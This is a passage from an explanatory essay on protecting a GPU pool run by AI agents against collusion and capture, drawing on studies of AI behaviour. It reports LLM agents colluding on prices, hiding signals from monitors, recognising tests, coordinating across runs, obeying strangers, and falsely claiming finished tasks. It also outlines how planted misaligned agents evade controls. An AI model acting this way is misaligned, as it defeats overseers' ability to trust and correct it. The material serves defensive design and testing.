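| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made almost no difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more under it, with its average collusion rating rising from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced rules reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, but the program had to issue sanctions in 81 of the 90 runs, for a total of 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

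These results are good evidence against relying on prompts, but they may overstate how well enforcement works. The program checked for the same specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could have improved their ratings by staying below its thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. Profits fell by only 16%, partly because of the fines. Firms under enforced rules also received a notice every round about their status and possible penalties, so the study doesn't separate the effects of the sanctions and the reminders.

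In the GPU pool, a similar program could look for owners that take turns winning blocks or never bid against each other. But it would sometimes penalise agents for sensible cooperation, such as dividing up tests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues (2026) that lists the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation as an open problem.

### Limits on identities

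Sanctions work only if an agent can't escape them by coming back under a new name. Douceur (2002) proved in *The Sybil Attack* that without a trusted authority, a system can't reliably tell whether two identities belong to different actors. Suppose the GPU pool admits any newcomer that finishes a computing task within an hour, and the task takes one ordinary machine the whole hour. An owner with ten machines can pass as ten agents, and if the tests happen at different times, one machine is enough to pass as any number.

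Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one agent from posing as several. If a newcomer needs only two members to vouch for it, two dishonest members can admit an unlimited number of fakes. Honest members can also be fooled if they run their tests at different times. With eight honest members, one machine could use four names and pass a different pair's test under each.

Douceur concludes that a system without an authority needs three conditions to stop members from posing as several. All actors must have nearly equal computing resources, all members must test all identities at the same time, and the members vouching for a newcomer must outnumber the faulty members. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. If they fail and each faulty actor can present *g* identities, a system that tolerates a fraction *φ* of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction *φ/g* of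 faulty actors.

Reputation systems have a similar limit. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied systems that calculate each member's reputation from who has rated whom. As Traupman explains, they proved that any such system is vulnerable to Sybil identities if a member's reputation depends only on its position in the network of ratings. An attacker can copy the whole network using fake members and ratings, and the copy of the most trusted member gets the same reputation as the original.

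The designer can break this symmetry by measuring trust outward from a member known to be honest. Traupman mentions a scheme by Feldman and colleagues based on maximum flow, the most trust that can pass from one member to another along chains of ratings. Trust can reach A's fakes only through A's real agents, so no fake can have a better reputation than those agents have earned. But A can still create many fakes with reputations that high.

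*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil identities. It usually requires a manual or in-person check, which can be slow and expensive, and the authority has to discover and revoke lost or stolen identities. Certification is practical for a pool with five owners, because the designer can check each owner's legal identity once, tie every agent to an owner, and limit hours and votes by owner. The limits fail if one person controls two of the owner companies, so the designer should also check who ultimately owns them.

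A designer who can't check who members are can instead require a deposit, or stake, that a member loses if caught using a fake identity. If a fake earns 10 credits a day and has a 1% chance of discovery each day, a deposit of 200 credits costs its owner only 2 credits a day on average. The deposit would have to be at least 1,000 credits to remove the profit.

The designer could instead make each member's votes depend on its stake. If a stake of *x* brings *f(x)* votes, splitting it never helps as long as

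*f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x + y)*

for all stakes *x* and *y*. Proportional votes meet this condition, but they let the richest owner buy control. Rules that favour small stakes do not meet it. If votes equal the square root of the stake, 100 credits bring 10 votes under one name and 20 under four names. Without checking identities, the designer can't give small members extra weight and also stop large ones from posing as small ones.

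### Restricted channels and mixed models

The designer could close the private channels that agents use to make agreements. Anthropic's sellers still matched prices through a public board, so the designer should also limit what agents learn about each other's bids. In the GPU pool, the system could keep bids sealed and tell each agent only whether it won and what it paid. Cartel members would then find it harder to notice when one of them breaks their agreement. But honest agents would lose information that helps them plan. Owners could also no longer check the results themselves, so an independent auditor should see the full record.

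Monitoring the remaining channels helps but can miss collusion. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note, agents can hide information in innocent-looking messages, and prices, quantities and timing can carry signals too. Rounding bids to whole credits and processing them together once a day would leave less room for such signals.

Using different models does not reliably prevent collusion either. In the Cournot study, when there were no rules, pairs of firms on different companies' models averaged a rating of about 3.2, and pairs on the same model averaged about 3.0. Mixing models reduces correlated errors, but agents on different models can still have the same reason to keep prices high.

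### Rewards for reporting a cartel

Competition authorities often let the first member to report a cartel escape punishment. For the GPU pool, let *V* be what an agent expects to earn if the cartel continues, *p* the chance that someone else exposes it, and *F* the fine. If exposure also ends the cartel's profits, an agent does better to report when its reward *R* satisfies

*R > (1 − p)V − pF*.

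Suppose *V* is 60 credits, *F* is 100 and *p* is 10%. Staying silent is worth 54 − 10 = 44 credits, so the reward has to be higher than that. If *p* rises to 40%, silence is worth 36 − 40 = −4, and escaping the fine is reason enough to report. An agent that expects its partners to report therefore has more reason to report first, so leniency can reinforce itself.

The reward should also not exceed 100 credits, because above that two agents could profit by staging a cartel, just as an overseer and an agent could profit by staging a violation. For a cartel of two, the designer should therefore set the reward between 44 and 100 credits.

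As with bribed overseers, no reward works if the partners can enforce secret payments to each other. Silence is worth 88 to the pair and reporting is worth *R* − 100, so *R* would have to exceed 188. A reward that large would make it profitable to stage cartels. But a cartel is easier to break if an agent can take its partner's bribe and then report anyway.

The designer must count owners when applying the rule. If A's agents collude with each other, A both receives the reward and pays the fine, so A has no reason to let any of them report. The system should also pay only for evidence that others can check, since a reward for accusations alone would encourage false ones.

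### Would diverse AI systems collude?

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that even very capable AI systems need not collude. His argument concerns systems he calls oracles, which answer questions but don't act as agents. He repeats it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested system. He concludes that designers can readily avoid collusion among oracles and therefore use them to work on AI safety.

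Diversity matters because a single member can break a conspiracy. Suppose 20 systems review a dangerous plan, each has a 90% chance of going along with a false assurance that it is safe, and one honest answer triggers an investigation. The false assurance goes unchallenged about 12% of the time if the systems decide independently, but 90% of the time if they always decide alike.

The objection is that similar training makes the systems less independent than they look. Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. In the Cournot study, mixed pairs colluded about as much as identical ones. But those firms met every round, remembered earlier rounds and both profited from high prices. An oracle that answers one question, keeps no memory and earns nothing from the others' success has much less reason to collude.

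A more general objection is that highly capable systems would look for ways to cooperate if all of them could gain. They might predict each other's choices without exchanging messages, and they wouldn't need the same goals, as long as their goals weren't exact opposites. Closing known channels may therefore not be enough to prevent collusion. Collusion might still fail under some arrangements, and the risk seems greater for two systems that deal with each other repeatedly than for many that answer isolated questions.

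The nine agents meet every day and compete for the same hours, so they are more like the Cournot firms than like Drexler's oracles. The designer should expect them to collude if they can. For reviewing merges and auditing bids, the designer can come closer to Drexler's conditions by using separate systems built on several models, giving each system one case at a time, and keeping no memory between cases.

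## Test the design before and during use

Rules that work separately can fail when combined. Max-min fairness, for example, is strategyproof because an owner that claims too many hours can't use the extra ones. If the designer also lets owners trade hours, C can claim 60 when it needs 25, receive 35, and sell the spare ten to A. A then pays for ten hours it would have received for free if every owner had reported honestly.

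Testing one agent at a time would miss this, and model developers publish few tests of groups. According to Anderson, as of August 2026 developers' safety reports on new models contained only one multi-agent evaluation, apart from some basic ones for Anthropic's Opus 5. The designer therefore has to test the whole system, starting with the checks that take the least work and put the least at risk.

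| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Check the assumptions behind each proof | Which deviations a guarantee covers | Whether real members fit the assumptions |
| Search for profitable deviations | That a particular lie or pact pays | That no other one does |
| Simulate with language-model agents | How particular models respond to the rules | How they would act when the consequences are real |
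| Plant members with hidden goals | Whether the rules stop those members | Whether the rules would stop a goal nobody thought to plant |
| Let people attack a live trial | Weaknesses that the simulation left out | How common those weaknesses are |
| Deploy in stages | How the system handles its real members and work | What members will do once they have more to gain |

### What to measure

The designer should define capture before the first test, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards. For the nine agents, a 30-day run could count as a capture if, for 14 days, one owner's share of the hours stays at least 10 percentage points above the share the rules were designed to give. It could also count if any group changes an entrenched rule without the required approval.

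If owner *o* uses *hₒ* hours during the run, the largest owner's share is

*maxₒ hₒ / Σₒ hₒ*.

A high share can be legitimate, as on the day A received 45 hours because others needed few. The designer should therefore subtract from it the share the owner would have had if everyone had reported honestly. This is easy in a simulation, where the designer sets the true needs. In live use, the designer has to estimate them from the jobs owners actually run.

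The designer can measure a planted minority's influence over decisions by replaying the same proposals with and without it and counting how many results change. Language models vary between runs, so some results will change anyway. If 6% of results differ between two replays without the planted agents, and 15% differ between replays with and without them, the planted agents account for about 9 percentage points.

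The gain from the best deviation found is the most that any member or group earned by breaking the rules, minus what it would have earned by complying. If several agents have the same owner, the designer should add up their gains, because the owner can order one agent to lose hours for another's benefit.

The designer should report the slowest detection and revocation times as well as the average, because a few slow cases can account for most of the misuse. The designer should also count the runs in which nobody noticed the misuse, because leaving them out would make detection look faster than it is.

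Finally, the designer should measure how much work the protections prevent when every agent is honest. This is the amount of work the agents complete without the protections minus the amount they complete with them. Without this test, a design could seem successful only because it blocks useful work along with abuse, as a repository would if it prevented capture by accepting no changes.

### Proofs and profitable deviations

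The designer should check whether a proof's assumptions hold in the actual system. The quorum of four owners assumes that at most one is faulty, so the designer should ask whether any two share a parent company. The simplest multi-task peer scoring assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the truth, which the designer can check on old changes of known quality. The scheduler's code may also differ from the rule in the proof. To test this, a separately written program can calculate the correct shares for thousands of random days and compare them with the scheduler's results.

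A search for deviations starts with simple lies. If owners claim hours in steps of five, each can make 21 claims between 0 and 100. Each pair can make 441 combinations of claims, so the ten possible pairs can make 4,410. A computer can try them all for thousands of simulated days. It will find C's false claim only if the simulation includes trading, so the search has to cover every rule that affects what members earn.

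The designer can reward a language model for finding profitable strategies, since nobody can list every message or code change an agent might write. But chance will make some strategies look better than they are. Suppose the model tries 1,000 strategies that are all worthless, and the measured gain from each has a standard error of 2 credits. The best will appear to gain about 6.5 credits. The designer should test the best strategy again on new runs before changing the rules to prevent it.

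### Simulations with language-model agents

The economic models behind these rules usually assume that members compare their options carefully. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested whether AI agents do this in a simulated market that they built at Microsoft. Some agents represent customers and others represent restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents search for businesses, ask questions, receive offers and pay. A customer's utility is

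*V × F − P*,

where *V* is the value of the order, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer wants and 0 otherwise. The smaller markets had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger ones had 100 and 300. The researchers ran each condition five times.

Agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues reported that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although GPT-4.1 chose contractors' first offers only 4.5 times as often as their third. Businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their prices or quality. If the nine agents traded hours by message, the owner with the fastest agent could win most of the trades without lying. The designer could instead collect offers for a fixed time and show them together in random order.

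More choice also led to worse purchases. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Some businesses tried to manipulate the agents with false credentials or hidden instructions. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the manipulators. These are 2025 models, so newer ones may have different rates. The market was static and agents learned nothing from earlier rounds, so it can't test reputation, saved credits or long-running collusion. These matter more to agents that meet every day.

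A contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference tested how agents cope with unfamiliar partners, using Concordia, a program that simulates social situations in text. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The 25 teams wrote software that guided the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, through five kinds of situation, such as haggling, organising a strike and forming an alliance between villages. In "resident" scenarios, most of the group used a team's agent and a minority behaved differently. In "visitor" scenarios, the team's agent was in the minority.

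The organisers kept 14 scenarios hidden until the final evaluation. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" agent. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues think the teams may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice scenarios. A designer can tune rules too closely in the same way, so should keep some attacks and partner agents hidden until the rules are final.

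Simulations are less reliable when models stand in for people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents with human players in a repeated social dilemma. Cooperation fell early and then stabilised in both groups, but the agents did not reproduce the behaviour of individual people. A simulation of the GPU pool can use the agents' own models, but its simulated human owners might behave very differently from the people who decide whether to suspend the scheduler.

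*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) applies a checklist by Zhou and colleagues (2025) that is useful for checking simulations of a design. It covers whether the agents have varied backgrounds, realistic ways to communicate and lasting memory, and whether the simulation rests on real data. It also covers whether the prompts hint at the desired behaviour and whether the agents know what the experiment is about.

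### How many runs are enough

Suppose 100 runs end without a capture. If the true rate of capture is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, so

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*.

After 100 clean runs, the capture rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If each run covers a month, a 3% rate means a 31% chance of at least one capture in a year, and a 1% rate means an 11% chance.

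Comparing two sets of rules can take more runs. At the usual 5% significance level, the designer needs about 75 runs per set to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a capture rate of 20% from one of 5%, and about 590 per set to distinguish 5% from 2%.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. Suppose 300 runs consist of ten scenarios repeated 30 times each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.2. By the formula used earlier for correlated votes, the 30 runs of each scenario count as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 4.4 independent runs. The whole test then counts as about 44 independent runs, and the true capture rate could be as high as almost 7%.

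Agents can also make test runs dependent on one another by communicating across runs. Anderson describes cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which instances of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs. The designer should therefore erase all shared storage after each run and block access to outside services.

A designer learns little about other models by running one model more times. If five randomly sampled models never capture the pool in thousands of runs, as many as 45% of all models could still be capable of capture, because the 95% confidence limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 0.45. Such limits also don't apply to a determined attacker, which can repeat a rare successful method every time.

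### A full test of the nine agents

A misaligned agent may not reveal itself during a test, so the designer has to plant misaligned agents. GovSim planted the greedy newcomer, and Anthropic planted the lying scout. In the GPU pool, the designer could privately instruct the planted agents to gain lasting control of the scheduler while appearing to cooperate.

The designer would test each of nine versions of the system under three conditions: with no planted agents, with owner A's three agents sharing the hidden goal, and with all five agents on the shared model sharing it. The designer has already assumed that these two groups might deviate.

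| Version | Change from the full rules | Main result to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Full rules | None | All the measures |
| Control | No protections: hours follow stated need and a simple majority decides merges | Whether planted agents can capture the pool |
| No fair shares | Hours follow stated need | Largest owner's share |
| No special quorum | Five of the nine agents can pass any change | Decisions reversed |
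| No peer scoring | Reviewers earn the same whatever they report | Bad changes approved |
| No revocation | The scheduler agent keeps its post for the whole run | Hours misused after detection |
| No audits | The overseer inspects no jobs | Time to detect |
| No minority reports | Objections have no effect | Bad changes merged |
| No collusion controls | Agents have private channels and see all bids | Gain from the best deviation found |

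The test takes 3,300 runs, with 300 of the full rules under each condition and 100 of every other version. Each run covers 30 simulated days. The designer could start with 30 runs of each version to find obvious failures before doing the rest. Every version should be tested on the same jobs, proposed changes and planted goals, so that luck isn't mistaken for an effect of the rules. Whoever scores the results shouldn't know which version produced them.

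The control version shows whether the attack works. If planted agents can't capture an unprotected pool, their failure against the full rules is no evidence that the rules protect it. The other agents should also receive a harmless private instruction of similar length, since any secret instruction might change how an agent behaves. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) used a similar control, replacing unfair tools with harmless ones, and also tested six versions of its prompts.

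Suppose planted agents capture the pool in 60 of 100 control runs, in none of the 300 runs with the full rules, and in 12 of 100 without the special quorum. The quorum matters. If there are also no captures without audits, audits may still be needed, because minority reports may be catching the same violations and the pool could fail if both were missing. The designer should therefore also remove protections in pairs. The seven protections make 21 pairs, so the designer should start with those that guard against the same attack.

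Tests should mostly measure what the agents do. *Colosseum* (2026), a system for auditing collusion, examines whether a language model can judge collusion from messages alone or whether auditors must also measure actions. In the GPU pool, auditors must measure actions too, because agents can match prices without exchanging a message.

A planted agent gets its goal from a prompt, but a misaligned agent's goal may come from its training. The planted agent might treat its secret goal as a game, or pursue it only while the instruction is fresh. Researchers can make the test more realistic by training the hidden goal into a model. In a blind auditing game by Marks and colleagues (2025), investigators examined a model trained with a hidden objective. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites this work among several studies of models with deliberately hidden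 objectives or behaviour. The owners could also test their overseer blind, without telling it which agent has the planted goal. The test still can't cover goals that nobody has imagined, because researchers choose the goal.

### Automated search for better rules

Once a simulation can score a set of rules, a program can use it to search for better rules. In an early example, the AI Economist (Zheng and colleagues, 2020), simulated workers learned to respond to taxes while a planner learned to set them.

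In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to rewards for two language models. They treat alignment as equilibrium design, meaning that the designer should judge rewards by how the agents behave after adapting to them. One model, the solver, writes a program or declines to answer. The other, the auditor, writes a test to expose a fault or does nothing.

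In theory, the two models are in an inspection game, where a heavier penalty reduces auditing but not misbehaviour. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let the rewards change during training. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had worked well but still trying those whose results were uncertain. It scored each set by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for a fault the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a fault nobody caught.

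The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and counted how often the solver gave a wrong program instead of declining, which they call hallucination. On held-out problems similar to the training problems, the rate fell from 61.9% to 28.6%, while fixed rewards left it near 60%. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, the rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% under simple fixed rewards.

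But on LiveCodeBench the new rewards scored worse on the designers' own measure. The solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems overall than the model trained with simple rewards, and even the untrained model scored higher. The rules had produced a balance between answering and declining that suited the training problems. The result also comes from one training run per method, on tasks where a computer can check every answer.

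A program that tunes the GPU pool's fines and quotas could make a similar mistake. It might set low fines because the simulated agents rarely save credits, but real agents do save them. Choosing the best of many candidates also makes weak rules look safe. Suppose the program tests 50 sets of rules 100 times each, and every set has a true capture rate of 3%. There is about a 91% chance that at least one set will have no captures. The designer should test the chosen rules in new runs, with attacks, jobs and models that were not used in the search.

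### Agents that recognise a test

This testing is less useful if agents can tell they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of the two, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

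An agent that recognizes a test could bias the results in either direction. It might behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or misbehave because it thinks a simulation has no real consequences. It could also hide its abilities. But a model that can identify a test when researchers ask doesn't necessarily consider whether it is being tested while it works, or change its behavior if it does.

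The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being in a test. It also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found at most small effects on the answers of open models. In *Trilemma* (2026), an office simulation with several agents, 41 of the 140 agents in the two roles examined for deception suspected a test. Its data rule out a large effect of this suspicion on deception, but not a modest one.

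Counting only the agents that mention a test would miss some that recognise one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

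The designer can make simulations harder to recognise by building them from the pool's real job queues, code changes and messages. A model can then try to tell simulated records from real ones, and the designer can fix the differences it finds. Both sets of records should come from the same model, because Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that which model wrote a record affected how much it seemed like a test. The designer can also plant a few violations in the live system, which makes it harder for agents to tell whether an opportunity to cheat is real or a test.

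### A live trial

People can find weaknesses that a simulation leaves out. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week trial in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six agents fail. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, email account and persistent memory, and could talk to people and other agents on a chat server.

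The researchers report eleven case studies and at least ten significant security breaches. Agents followed instructions from people who weren't their owners, revealed private information and used resources without limit. One disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret. Some said they had finished tasks when the state of the system contradicted their reports. The designer of the GPU pool should therefore measure the system directly instead of relying on what agents report.

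Some failures arose only because several agents were present. One agent passed an outsider's instructions to another without being asked. Two other agents correctly judged a message to be fraudulent, but their agreement was weak evidence because both had relied on an account that the sender claimed to control. A simulation that assumed independent checks would have counted their agreement as two confirmations.

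Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures exist, which takes only one example of each, and didn't estimate how often they happen. They also gave the agents unusually broad permissions, didn't follow the software's security advice, and let several people use it, which its developers hadn't intended. A better-configured system might therefore avoid many of these failures. For the GPU pool, the owners could invite outsiders to attack a copy with no valuable data, pay them for each new weakness they find, and add every successful attack to the simulation.

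The trial also needs strong containment. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 700 agents that were supposed to be confined to a test acted against live systems.

Google's Minecraft experiment, described in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), had better safeguards. The agents played in an isolated world where their programs could control only their own characters. A separate agent watched for cheating, the system recorded every message and program, and researchers could pause or stop the run at any time. They never needed to, so the run doesn't show how well this would have worked against agents that resisted. The owners of the GPU pool should practise stopping the trial before they let anyone attack it.

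### Deployment in stages

After the trial, the owners can give the system real authority a little at a time.

| Stage | What the system controls | Before moving to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Nothing; people compare its decisions with their own | Two weeks without an unexplained difference |
| Limited | 10 GPU-hours a day and changes to documentation | 30 days without a stop, and a successful revocation drill |
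| Partial | 50 GPU-hours a day and ordinary code | 60 days without a stop, and another drill |
| Full | 100 GPU-hours a day and all code except entrenched rules | Monitoring and drills continue |

The owners should agree in advance on what will stop the system, such as one owner's share staying 10 points above its estimated entitlement for a week, anyone changing an entrenched rule without approval, or a revocation drill taking more than a minute. A program outside the members' control would then freeze merges and give each owner a quota of 20 hours until people had investigated. In the DeepMind cheating case, by contrast, no objection could stop the grading.

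Stop conditions that are too sensitive will interrupt honest work. A condition with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day has a 26% chance of stopping the system at least once in 30 days. The designer can use the simulated runs with no planted agents to set thresholds that honest agents rarely cross.

A clean record in use can make a design look safer than it is. Even if every day were independent, 30 days without a capture would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a daily capture rate as high as about 9.5%. A misaligned agent might also behave well at every stage until it had enough authority to make an attack worthwhile. The owners should therefore keep the audits, planted violations and human approval of entrenched changes after the system reaches full authority.

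The owners also need to test again whenever an owner joins, a rule changes or a model is replaced. If the developer of the shared model releases a stronger version, five of the nine agents could change on the same day, and the earlier results might no longer apply to them. The owners should first run the new version through the simulation and then return the pool to the limited stage. If they can keep the old version running, they should switch the five agents one at a time, so that a new fault doesn't immediately affect a majority of the votes.
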